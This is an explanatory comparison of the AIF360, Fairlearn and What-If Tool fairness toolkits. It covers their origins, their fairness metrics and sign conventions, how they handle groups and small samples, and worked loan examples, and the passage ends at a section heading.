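# AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool: A Comparison of Open-Source Fairness Toolkits

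## The three toolkits and the ideas they share

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Fairlearn and the What-If Tool are free software packages for checking whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently. A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions about new cases using patterns found in past ones. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing as areas where such predictions now support decisions about people. If past decisions put women at a disadvantage, or if the records describe women less accurately than men, a model trained on those records can put women at a disadvantage too.

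All three packages date from 2018. AIF360 came from IBM, Fairlearn from Microsoft and the What-If Tool from Google. AIF360 and Fairlearn are Python libraries, and both include algorithms for reducing the differences they measure. The What-If Tool is a visual interface where users can view a model's predictions, edit individual cases and move the cut-offs that separate a yes from a no.

### Where they came from

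IBM Research built AIF360 in 2018 with staff in Yorktown Heights, New Delhi and Bangalore. IBM's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes the work as a summer project. The first version included nine correction algorithms from the research literature and 71 metrics. IBM published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use and change the code. By contrast, Bellamy and colleagues note that the licence of Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, ruled out commercial use at the time. In July 2020 IBM moved AIF360 to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI software. That September, LF AI (2020) announced that the transfer was complete and promised "vendor-neutral and open governance", meaning that no single company would control the project. AIF360 entered as an incubation project, the first stage of membership. LF AI still describes it that way and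 offers the toolkit in both Python and R.

Miro Dudík started Fairlearn at Microsoft Research in New York in May 2018, as a small Python package to accompany a research paper on training fair classifiers. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Dudík and Hanna Wallach then tried to bring the method to industry and found that few practitioners wanted to correct a model that gives yes-or-no answers, which was the problem the paper solved. Many wanted help finding out whether they had a fairness problem at all, so assessment became a central part of the package. Contributors from Azure ML, Microsoft's cloud service for machine learning, helped to expand it in the second half of 2019, and the project adopted independent governance in 2021. Microsoft employees stayed involved. Four of the six maintainers who wrote the project's main paper, *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), list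 Microsoft as their affiliation, though one of the four had moved to Google by the time the paper appeared. The code carries the MIT licence, which also allows commercial use.

Google launched the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018 as a feature of TensorBoard, the browser dashboard for its machine-learning framework TensorFlow. The tool came out of PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google initiative that tries to let a broader set of people examine and debug machine-learning systems (Wexler, 2018, *The What-If Tool*). Like AIF360, it is licensed under Apache 2.0. Unlike the other two toolkits, it never passed to a foundation or an independent community. PAIR moved the code out of TensorBoard into its own repository around the turn of 2020, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists PAIR as the owner. TensorBoard's release notes have since labelled the plugin unsupported.

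### One loan example

One example can illustrate much of the vocabulary of all three toolkits. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a bank that grants or refuses small loans based on a single number. The What-If Tool's makers name this work as a motivation for their own.

The bank has records of past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. It uses these records to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, here "will repay" and "will default". Many classifiers first compute a score that is meant to rise with the likelihood of repayment. The bank then sets a decision threshold, approves applicants who score above it and rejects the rest.

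The best threshold depends on the bank's goal as well as the data. Wattenberg and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. A loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 70%, because the expected gain (0.7 × $300 = $210) equals the expected loss (0.3 × $700 = $210). A bank that wants to maximize profit should lend only above that point, while a bank that wants to make as many correct predictions as possible would lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying.

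A favourable outcome is a decision that benefits the person, in this example getting the loan. Here the favourable outcome is a positive prediction, but it can also be a negative one. Bellamy and colleagues also count not being arrested as a favourable outcome, and in that case the person benefits when a model predicts no crime.

To see how well the classifier works, the bank runs it on people whose behaviour it already knows and compares prediction with fact. There are four possible results for each person, and a table that counts them is a confusion matrix. Suppose that the test data contain 100 blue and 100 orange applicants, that 50 in each group would repay, and that one threshold for everybody gives these (invented) counts:

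| | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (true positive) | 40 | 30 |
| Would repay, does not get it (false negative) | 10 | 20 |
| Would default, gets the loan (false positive) | 10 | 5 |
| Would default, does not get it (true negative) | 40 | 45 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction, which is 50% for blue applicants and 35% for orange ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives, here the people who would repay, that the model predicts as positive. It is 80% for the blue group (40 out of 50) and 60% for the orange group (30 out of 50). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives, here the people who would default, that the model predicts as positive. It is 20% for the blue group and 10% for the orange group.

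Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, shows little of this. It is 80% for the blue group and 75% for the orange group, yet the bank refuses 40% of the orange applicants who would have repaid, against 20% of the blue ones. The two groups are equally creditworthy and the bank used the same cut-off for both, but the same score does not mean the same thing for each group. Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay on the What-If Tool's website, gives a realistic way for this to happen: maternity leave creates gaps in women's work histories, and a model may give women lower scores because of them.

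In this example, colour is the protected attribute, the characteristic the bank uses to group people for a fairness check. Fairlearn's documentation calls this a sensitive feature. Bellamy and colleagues give race, gender, caste and religion as examples, and add that protected attributes depend on the application. AIF360 users also have to declare which values of the attribute are privileged, meaning which groups have historically had a systematic advantage.

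Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* page gives two reasons why deleting an attribute such as race from the data does not make a model fair. First, other features, called proxies, often carry the same information. In the United States, for example, a person's ZIP code correlates well with race, so a model without a race column can still use race indirectly through the address. Second, without the column, nobody can easily check how the model affects each race.

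### Fair to groups, or fair to individuals

Group fairness requires some statistic to be similar across groups. Someone has to choose that statistic, and the loan example shows how much the choice matters.

If the bank wants equal selection rates (demographic parity), it can lower the threshold for orange applicants until 50 of them get loans, of whom, say, 42 would repay and 8 would default. The orange TPR is then 84% against 80% for the blue group, so creditworthy blue applicants are now at a disadvantage. If the bank wants equal TPRs instead (equal opportunity), it stops lowering the threshold a little earlier, when 40 orange repayers and, say, 7 orange defaulters get loans. Creditworthy people in both groups then have the same 80% chance of a loan. But demographic parity fails, because the selection rate is 50% for blue applicants and 47% for orange. Equalised odds, which requires equal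 FPRs as well as equal TPRs, also fails, because the FPR is 20% for blue applicants and 14% for orange. Wattenberg and colleagues get the same reversal in their own simulation, where demographic parity leaves qualified blue applicants with fewer loans than qualified orange ones.

Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment, whatever their groups. Suppose the bank sets a threshold of 60 for blue applicants and 55 for orange ones. If a blue and an orange applicant both score 58, only the orange one gets the loan. This violates individual fairness if equal scores mean the two applicants are equally likely to repay. But if the score understates how likely orange applicants are to repay, the orange applicant is the better risk, and the two are not similar in the respect that matters. Individual fairness therefore still requires a hard judgement about what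 counts as similar.

Weinberger illustrates this disagreement with five imaginary experts who advise a mortgage lender. One would require 60% certainty of repayment for men and women alike. Another would accept 60% for men and 30% for women, to make up for bias in the historical data. The experts don't reach agreement, and Weinberger concludes that people have to decide what is fair because the software cannot. Bellamy and colleagues take a similar view. They cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once, and they defend AIF360's many metrics by arguing that no single one suits every context.

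### Three places to intervene

A bank that finds a gap between groups that it wants to reduce can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some past borrowers more weight than others. In-processing, called in-training in Fairlearn's terminology, changes the training procedure to search for an accurate classifier among those that also keep the gap small. Post-processing leaves the classifier alone and changes its outputs, as the bank did above when it gave the orange group a lower threshold.

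Which of these the bank can use depends largely on what it controls. Bellamy and colleagues explain that someone who can edit the training data can use pre-processing, and someone who can alter the learning procedure can use in-processing. A bank that buys its scores from an outside firm can use only post-processing. Even so, Wattenberg and colleagues report a result by Hardt and two co-authors that essentially any scoring system has thresholds that meet demographic parity or equal opportunity. They add that equal-opportunity thresholds give the makers of the scoring system a reason to build a better one, because these thresholds shift the burden of an uncertain score onto the makers and away from the group that the score describes badly.

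### What the makers set out to do

IBM's team wanted to move fairness algorithms out of research papers and into companies, and to give researchers a common framework for sharing and comparing methods. Both goals depend on a single interface. In AIF360, every correction algorithm takes in a dataset and returns a dataset, whichever of the three stages it belongs to, and the commands resemble those of scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. A developer who has learned to run one algorithm can therefore try another with little new code. Researchers can also add their own algorithms. Bellamy and colleagues report that, within days of the release, an outside researcher asked to contribute his group's algorithm and later told them the job had not taken long, though they note that this is one user's experience.

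IBM said AIF360 differed from other open-source efforts partly because it focused on reducing bias, not only measuring it. Fairlearn's founders also started with an algorithm for reducing bias, but later put more emphasis on assessment. The project says conversations with practitioners prompted this change. It gives no figures to support that account, but the change fits the rest of Fairlearn's outlook. Weerts and colleagues call fairness a "sociotechnical challenge" because unfairness has social as well as technical sources. They argue that running code on a system therefore cannot fully "de-bias" it or guarantee that it is fair. Their more modest goal is to help practitioners find out who might be harmed, compare the effects of different corrections and make trade-offs that suit their case. They add that sometimes the right course is to argue against deploying the system.

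Their paper focuses on two kinds of harm. Allocation harms, the only kind covered by the loan example, arise when a system distributes opportunities or resources, as when software that recommends patients for special care selects Black patients less often than equally sick white ones. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others, as when an image classifier makes more errors on photographs of women with darker skin.

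Bellamy and colleagues at IBM do not claim that their software settles what is fair, either. They write that fairness "defies simple definition" and that their metrics deal with distributive justice, the question of who gets which benefits, and leave out other kinds of justice, such as compensation for harm already done. This caution comes in the conclusion of the AIF360 paper, after a long description of the software. Weerts and colleagues give similar caution more emphasis in Fairlearn by putting it on the first pages of their paper and integrating teaching material on social context into the user guide.

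The What-If Tool covers more than fairness. It was designed to let people investigate a model's behaviour without writing a new program for each question. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from lending, such as whether an applicant would have got the loan if she were male, and how much difference a slightly higher income would have made. The tool treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, without access to its internal workings. Users can examine fairness in a tab that lets them compare groups and adjust the threshold for each.

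At the launch, Wexler promised analysis "without writing code" and hoped to attract non-programmers. That held for models built with TensorFlow's own components. For other models, users work in a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) and supply a Python function that obtains the model's predictions, so the later paper's phrase "minimal coding" is more accurate. Wexler and colleagues first had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind. Over 15 months of studies with users inside and outside Google, they found that users needed a trained model and a dataset, which journalists and activists rarely have. They narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers.

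AIF360's makers also tried to reach non-programmers, through a website where business users can try the metrics and corrections on ready-made datasets. Users still need the library to work on their own data.

| Toolkit | Purpose | Form | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Bring fairness metrics and correction algorithms from research into industry | Library for Python and R, with a web demonstration | Fairness researchers, developers and data scientists; business users for the demonstration |
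| Fairlearn | Assess fairness-related harms and compare ways to reduce them | Python library with a user guide and teaching material | Data scientists and other practitioners |
| What-If Tool | Probe a trained model by changing cases and thresholds | Visual interface in TensorBoard or a notebook | People with some machine-learning experience who want to write little code |

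## What data, models and groups each toolkit can handle

The bank in the loan example had two groups of applicants and made yes-or-no decisions, but real cases are often more complicated. An attribute such as religion or caste has many values, a person belongs to several groups at once, and some models predict a price or choose among ten categories. The three toolkits represent people differently, which affects how large a gap the user sees.

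### Privileged and unprivileged groups in AIF360

AIF360 has two interfaces. In the original one, the user first wraps a table of data in a Dataset object, which holds each person's features, protected attributes and label (the outcome, such as "repaid"). The object also records every change an algorithm makes, so the user can trace a corrected dataset back to the raw one.

To load a table into AIF360, the user specifies the label column, the protected attributes, the favourable labels and the privileged attribute values. According to the toolkit's reference page, the software then deletes every row with a missing value and turns text categories into columns of ones and zeros. It recodes each protected attribute as 1 for privileged and 0 for everyone else, and the label as 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable.

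Two of these steps can distort a fairness check. Deleting incomplete rows removes more people from groups whose records have more gaps. Recoding merges groups, so a race column with five text values becomes White and not-White if the user declares only "White" privileged. The software does not recode attributes that are already numerical, so a user can keep the five groups separate by numbering them first. But unless the user declares a privileged value, AIF360's basic dataset class uses the highest number, which may belong to the wrong group.

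To compare groups in AIF360, the user gives the metric a list of privileged groups and a list of unprivileged groups, which must not overlap. A group can combine attributes, such as sex and age. In an example from the toolkit's documentation, men in one age band are privileged, while men in the other age band and all women are unprivileged. Almost every comparison is between the two lists, though a few inequality indices can treat each combination of attributes as a separate group.

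AIF360's newer interface drops the Dataset object and keeps the data in an ordinary table from pandas, Python's standard library for tabular data. The protected attributes are stored as row labels, so a race column keeps all its values. *Getting Started* recommends this interface and says that all future development will go there. For the basic comparison, though, the user still names one privileged value, and AIF360 defines the unprivileged group as everybody else.

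Version 0.5.0 of AIF360 (2022), released in September 2022, added two functions that keep all the groups separate. The first, `intersection`, computes a metric for every combination of the chosen attributes. In AIF360's example, which uses German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, 74% of older men, 70% of older women, 61% of younger men and 55% of younger women have good credit. The second, `one_vs_rest`, compares each group in turn with all the others pooled. The newer interface also has `bias_scan`, which searches for badly affected subgroups that the user may not have thought to name.

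These functions are easy to miss. *OxonFair*, a 2024 paper by Delaney, Fu and colleagues that introduces a rival toolkit, includes a comparison table in which AIF360 does not support three or more groups. The paper's text limits this claim to AIF360's methods for setting a separate threshold for each group. The table was already out of date about what AIF360 can measure when the paper appeared.

The *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* warns that AIF360's newer interface does not yet support everything in the older one, and the introductory guide mentions slight differences in their results. Anyone who publishes an AIF360 result should therefore state which interface produced it.

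### Fairlearn's MetricFrame

Fairlearn does not require a special data format or a privileged group. Its main assessment tool, MetricFrame, takes one or more metric functions and three lists of equal length: the actual outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group. It applies each function to each group separately, which Weerts and colleagues call disaggregated evaluation. Users can choose scikit-learn metrics, such as accuracy, or write their own.

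Fairlearn's MetricFrame accepts any number of sensitive features and groups people by each combination of their values. Two values for sex and six for religion give up to twelve groups. MetricFrame also accepts control features, which divide people into bands before groups are compared. A bank that expects to approve more high-income applicants can use income as a control feature to measure the gap between groups within each income band.

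Suppose 80% of blue applicants and 20% of orange applicants have high incomes, and the bank approves 70% of high-income and 20% of low-income applicants, whatever their colour. The selection rates are then 60% for the blue group and 30% for the orange group, a gap of 30 points. With income as a control feature, Fairlearn compares the groups within each income band, and the gap is zero in both bands. Which figure matters depends on why orange applicants earn less. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* page recommends particular caution with control features because past discrimination may have lowered a group's income.

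### Slices in the What-If Tool

In the What-If Tool, the user opens the Performance + Fairness tab, picks a feature and gets a table with one row, or slice, for each of its values. Picking two features gives a row for each combination. The features can be any columns in the data, and the user doesn't have to label any group as privileged. For a yes-or-no model, according to Wexler and colleagues, the tool shows each slice's accuracy, percentages of false positives and false negatives, confusion matrix, and curve of true against false positive rates. The largest slices come first, but the user can sort by accuracy instead.

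Users can get around the limit of two features by merging two columns into one before loading the data. A column with values such as "woman, rural" counts as a single feature, so crossing it with religion gives a three-way analysis.

### Four groups, three answers

Suppose that a bank has four equally large groups of applicants, with these selection rates:

| Group | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
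| B | 50% |
| C | 30% |
| D | 20% |

If an AIF360 user declares A privileged, the toolkit compares A with B, C and D pooled, whose combined selection rate is (50 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 33.3%. AIF360 subtracts the privileged rate from the unprivileged one, which gives 33.3 − 60 = −26.7 percentage points. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, which gives 60 − 20 = 40 points. The What-If Tool shows one row for each of the four groups, and the user reads the selection rates from the confusion matrices. All three results are correct, but AIF360's omits the differences among B, C and D, Fairlearn's omits the rates for B and C, and the What-If Tool's omits a single figure for the gap.

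The 27-point figure doesn't show the differences among B, C and D. Group B does nearly as well as A, while D's rate is a third of A's. The figure would be the same if B and C both had rates of 50% and D got no loans. It also depends on the sizes of the groups. If B had ten times as many applicants as each of the others, the pooled rate would rise to 46% and the gap would shrink to 14 points, even though no group's own rate had changed.

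The choice of privileged group matters just as much. If the user declares both A and B privileged, the metric compares 55% with 25%, a gap of 30 points. If the user numbers the groups 1 to 4 and relies on the original interface's default, D, the worst-off group, is privileged. Using that default in the metric gives +27 points, as if the unprivileged groups had the advantage. In the newer interface the default privileged value is 1, so the same numbering makes A privileged. AIF360's `one_vs_rest` avoids the choice and returns −27, −13, +13 and +27 for A, B, C and D, where a positive number means that the other groups do better.

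Fairlearn's 40-point gap depends only on the rates for A and D. The gap would be the same if B and C both had rates of 60%, so that only D did badly, or if both had rates of 20%, so that only A did well. MetricFrame keeps all four rates, and a user can print them, but a report that quotes only the gap omits them.

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem of combining many groups' rates into one score. It compared four profiles of four groups each, all with a lowest rate of 10% and a highest of 90%. The largest-gap rule gave all four profiles the same score. Other rules gave the profiles different scores but ranked them in conflicting orders.

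They then trained seven standard models on Adult, a US census dataset, and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one rule. One was the fairest when judged by the largest gap between any two groups, but the most biased when judged by how many pairs of groups differ by more than a set amount. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a few of the groups are small, but noise cannot explain the result for the invented profiles. A user who picks a model by Fairlearn's default gap is therefore choosing to prioritize the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

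The What-If Tool shows all four rates in its rows, but users have to compare them themselves, and there is no single figure for a report or an automatic check. This works well with four rows. Crossing a six-value attribute with a five-value one gives up to 30 rows and 435 pairs, and few people will compare them all.

### When groups become very small

Combining attributes such as sex and race quickly produces tiny groups. The What-If Tool's census demonstration uses 500 people, 339 men and 161 women. Splitting the women by race leaves some groups with very few people, and in a group of five, one decision changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points.

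Fairlearn's documentation includes a toy dataset of 18 people in six intersecting groups. The true positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in two others, which is the largest possible gap, but each of these three groups has only two members and one actual positive. Fairlearn strongly recommends printing the number of people beside every metric for this reason. The count helps, but it can still make a true positive rate look more reliable than it is, because the rate depends only on the actual positives.

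Small groups also increase the largest-minus-smallest gap. Suppose a bank approves 40% of applicants in every group. In samples of 1,000 people from each of four groups, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 3 percentage points. In samples of 10 people from each group, the average gap will be about 32 points. Adding more groups increases the expected gap further, because each is another chance for an extreme value.

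If a combination has no members, Fairlearn shows "NaN" (not a number) instead of a result. AIF360's pooling merges small groups into a large one, which gives steadier figures but hides the small groups. AIF360 also offers a smoothed selection rate, which adds a small constant α to the number selected and α times the number of possible outcomes to the group's size. With α = 1 and two outcomes, the smoothed rate is 25% for a group in which 0 of 2 people got a loan and 0.1% for one in which 0 of 1,000 did. This stops two refusals from counting as proof of total exclusion, but only more data can show how the bank would treat a third applicant.

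### Types of model and data

To measure fairness, AIF360 and Fairlearn mostly need actual outcomes, predictions and groups, and they do not need the model's input. A hospital can therefore use either one to compare an X-ray classifier's errors for men and women, although neither toolkit processes X-rays.

Delaney and colleagues write that, according to the documentation, neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn can be applied to text or images, but the current documentation is less restrictive. Fairlearn's team have not looked at text or image data, but they say their metrics work for any classifier or regression model, whatever the data. Their correction algorithms should work too, if the model has the usual `fit` and `predict` commands for training and prediction. According to AIF360's guide, the toolkit is best suited to tables, and most of its metrics need only labels and protected attributes.

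| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | Yes; the main use | Yes | Yes, with adjustable thresholds |
| Three or more classes | Basic support | Any suitable metric; two correction algorithms | Accuracy and confusion matrix for each slice |
| Regression (predicting a number) | Dataset class and some corrections | Any suitable metric; some corrections | Mean, absolute and squared error for each slice |
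| Text | Metrics on a classifier's predictions | Metrics; corrections possible, but the project has not explored them | Accepts text features |
| Images | Metrics on a classifier's predictions | Metrics; corrections possible, but the project has not explored them | Displays images and lets users replace them |
| Generative models | No dedicated functions | No dedicated functions | No dedicated functions |
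| Machine-learning frameworks | Metrics: any; corrections follow scikit-learn conventions | Metrics: any; most corrections need `fit` and `predict` | TensorBoard: models on TensorFlow Serving; notebook: any |
| Practical data limit | Computer's memory | Computer's memory | About 100,000 table rows or 2,000 small images on a laptop |
| Latest release as of June 2026 | 0.6.1 (April 2024) | 0.14.0 (June 2026) | 1.8.1 (October 2021) |

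For problems with three or more classes, AIF360 has a dataset class that its release notes describe as support for "basic multiclass problems". It has a separate one for regression, which also sorts people into privileged and unprivileged groups. Fairlearn is more flexible here because its MetricFrame accepts any function the user gives it.

Users can install AIF360 on their own computers with one command and keep their data there. Some published comparisons wrongly list IBM's cloud as a requirement. The confusion may come from AIF360's web demonstration, which Bellamy and colleagues present as an example of how to deploy the toolkit to the cloud.

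The What-If Tool can work with models built outside TensorFlow, although the version inside TensorBoard is mostly limited to TensorFlow. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* lists two requirements for that version: the model must run on TensorFlow Serving, a program that answers prediction requests, and the data must be in TensorFlow's own file format. Neither requirement applies in a notebook, because the user's own prediction function can call a scikit-learn model, a PyTorch network or another company's server.

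Fairlearn also works with several frameworks. Its most general correction algorithm wraps ordinary models from scikit-learn or XGBoost, a library for decision trees. Another method trains neural networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

The What-If Tool's data display holds everything in local memory, which keeps sensitive records off remote servers but limits how many fit. Wexler and colleagues estimated in 2019 that laptops of the time could handle about 100,000 rows for tables with 10 to 100 columns, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. Newer machines may handle more.

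A lender with ten million customers would still have to take a sample, and sampling affects small groups most. A community that makes up 0.1% of customers would have about 100 people in a random sample of 100,000, and splitting them by sex would leave about 50 in each subgroup. The lender could oversample that community, but the overall figures would then no longer represent all its customers.

Fairlearn is the only one of the three toolkits with a release in 2025 or 2026. Python and its libraries keep changing, so a package with no release since 2021 may need older versions of the software it depends on.

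### Large language models

None of the three toolkits has functions for testing open-ended text from a large language model, but they can help when the model is used as a classifier. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject" can save the answers, add each applicant's sex and compare selection rates with AIF360 or Fairlearn. The What-If Tool could also call the model through a Python function, so a user could edit an application and see whether the answer changes.

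Open-ended text takes much more work outside the toolkit. Suppose the company wants to know whether a model writes warmer reference letters for men than for women. Someone has to write the prompts, generate many letters, and have people or another model score each letter for warmth. MetricFrame can then average the scores by sex and compute the gap. But if the scoring model rates the same letter as warmer when it contains a man's name, the computed gap will include that error, and MetricFrame cannot detect it.

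Other libraries have started to cover part of this work. According to Oracle's *Release Notes*, Oracle added metrics to its Guardian AI library in March 2025 to measure whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than another.

Reducing a gap is harder still. A company that rents a language model over the internet can usually use only post-processing, like the bank that buys its scores. It can set thresholds only if the model produces a usable score for each application.

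## How each toolkit measures fairness

The toolkits use different formulas, so two people who agree on the groups can still report different gaps. Suppose a bank tests its model on 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and an applicant counts as qualified if they would repay the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, gets the loan (true positive) | 40 | 24 |
| Qualified, does not get it (false negative) | 10 | 16 |
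| Unqualified, gets the loan (false positive) | 10 | 6 |
| Unqualified, does not get it (true negative) | 40 | 54 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive, which here means qualified. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. In this example, 40 of the 50 borrowers in group A repay, as do 24 of the 30 in group B. In AIF360, the user declares A privileged and B unprivileged.

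*Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook by the Fairlearn maintainer Hilde Weerts, sorts group metrics into three families. Independence metrics compare selection rates, whether or not the predictions were right. Misclassification metrics compare error rates, such as the TPR and FPR. Calibration metrics check whether a given prediction means the same thing in every group. For a yes-or-no model, comparing precision is a rough equivalent. The bank's model fails the independence and misclassification tests but passes a test of equal precision.

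### Selection rates

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Both toolkits can express the gap as a difference or as a ratio, but they choose the order of the groups differently:

- AIF360's statistical parity difference = unprivileged rate − privileged rate = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20
- Fairlearn's demographic parity difference = highest rate − lowest rate = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20
- AIF360's disparate impact ratio = unprivileged rate / privileged rate = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60
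- Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio = lowest rate / highest rate = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means parity. The two measures can rank disparities differently. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.50. If it approves 90% and 80%, the difference is larger, at 0.10, but the ratio is closer to parity, at 0.89.

AIF360 can also apply its two formulas to the data before anyone trains a model. Bellamy and colleagues put these metrics in a separate class that needs only one dataset. In the example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, so the difference in the data is −0.10 and the ratio is 0.80. The model doubled that difference, a kind of change that AIF360 measures with differential fairness bias amplification. This metric is positive when a classifier has increased the bias in the data. The Fairlearn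 project has no concrete plans to detect bias in datasets, although a user could pass the recorded outcomes to MetricFrame in place of predictions.

For models that predict a number, such as a salary, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines demographic parity more strictly, requiring each group to have the same share of predictions above every possible cut-off. Equal averages are not enough, because one group's predictions could cluster in the middle while the other's are at the extremes. Fairlearn's ready-made difference function covers only classification, so users with a regression model have to compare averages or write their own test.

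The gap between two groups' selection rates can also reverse when the user splits the data further. Fairlearn's guide cites graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men had a higher overall admission rate than women. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments. Of the 85 departments, only four showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. A user can check for such a reversal by passing the department to MetricFrame as a control feature.

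### Error rates

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so it concerns only the qualified applicants. AIF360's equal opportunity difference is the unprivileged TPR minus the privileged TPR:

0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

In Fairlearn, a user can get the same gap, without the minus sign, by passing the TPR function to MetricFrame and asking for the difference between groups.

Equalised odds adds the false positive rate, so a toolkit has to combine two gaps into one figure. AIF360's best-known metric for this, the average odds difference, takes their mean:

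½ × [(FPR of B − FPR of A) + (TPR of B − TPR of A)] = ½ × [(0.10 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80)] = −0.15

By default, Fairlearn's equalised odds difference ignores the signs and takes the larger gap:

max(|0.60 − 0.80|, |0.10 − 0.20|) = 0.20

Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which takes the smaller of the TPR and FPR ratios. Here they are 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, respectively, so the result is 0.50.

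With more than two groups, the TPR and FPR gaps in Fairlearn's calculation can come from different pairs of groups. In Fairlearn's example of 18 made-up people in groups a, b and c, the TPR is highest in b and lowest in c, while the FPR is highest in a and lowest in b. The equalised odds difference of 1.0 comes from the comparison of a and b. The function does not report which groups or which rate produced it, so a user needs the full MetricFrame to find out.

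AIF360 also offers versions of the error rates that use the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions. The generalised TPR is the average score of the people who are truly positive. Two qualified applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both get loans at a threshold of 0.50 and count equally towards the ordinary TPR, but the higher score raises the generalised TPR more. This helps a bank that expects to move its threshold later.

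### How conventions change the result

The minus signs in AIF360's results depend on which group the user declares privileged. If the user swaps A and B, the statistical parity difference becomes +0.20 and the disparate impact ratio becomes 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67. An automatic check that flags only ratios that are too low would then pass the model. Fairlearn's figures stay the same, but they don't show which group is worse off.

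The privileged group for the same attribute can change from one dataset to the next. In their experiments, Bellamy and colleagues treat men as privileged in the Adult census data and women as privileged in COMPAS, a dataset about whether US defendants reoffended. A negative number therefore means a disadvantage for women in the Adult data and for men in COMPAS.

Bellamy and colleagues explain that the privileged group benefits more when the statistical parity, average odds or equal opportunity difference is below zero, or when the disparate impact ratio is below 1. The below-zero rule does not apply to all of AIF360's differences. Group B's false negative rate is 40% and group A's is 20%, so AIF360's false negative rate difference is +0.20, which describes the same disparity as the TPR difference of −0.20.

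IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, a help page for one of the company's commercial products, mixes up the signs of the statistical parity difference. It defines the metric as the rate of the monitored group minus the rate of the reference group, but then states that a value under zero means higher benefits for the monitored group. By that reading, −0.20 would mean that group B is better off, although B gets fewer loans.

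The toolkits also differ on which outcome counts as positive. AIF360 always treats the favourable outcome as positive. For COMPAS, that is not reoffending, so a false positive is a person who is predicted not to reoffend but does. Fairlearn's guide uses the more common convention for such models, in which a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. AIF360's false positive rate is therefore Fairlearn's false negative rate. The larger of the two equalised odds gaps is the same under either convention, but equal opportunity changes because it uses only one of the two rates. Ratios also change. If the bank codes a refusal as the positive prediction, the rates in the example become 50% and 70%, and Fairlearn's ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though the same people get loans.

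Averaging the TPR and FPR gaps can hide both of them. Suppose a second bank also tests 100 people from each group, and 50 in each are qualified. It gives loans to 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people in group A, and to 30 qualified and 15 unqualified people in group B. The TPR gap is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 and the FPR gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, so AIF360's average odds difference is zero. The selection rate is 45% in both groups, so the model also satisfies demographic parity. But it makes 15 mistakes about group A and 35 about group B.

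| Metric | First bank | First bank, with B declared privileged | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360: statistical parity difference | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Fairlearn: demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AIF360: disparate impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Fairlearn: demographic parity ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AIF360: equal opportunity difference | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
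| AIF360: average odds difference | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| AIF360: average absolute odds difference | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn: equalised odds difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

AIF360's average absolute odds difference drops the signs before averaging, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. For the newer interface, the AIF360 reference lists an `average_odds_error` alongside the signed difference. AIF360 has also added an `equalized_odds_difference` that takes the larger gap, as Fairlearn does. Users can therefore get comparable figures from the two toolkits, but they have to choose each function by its formula rather than its name.

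### What the What-If Tool counts

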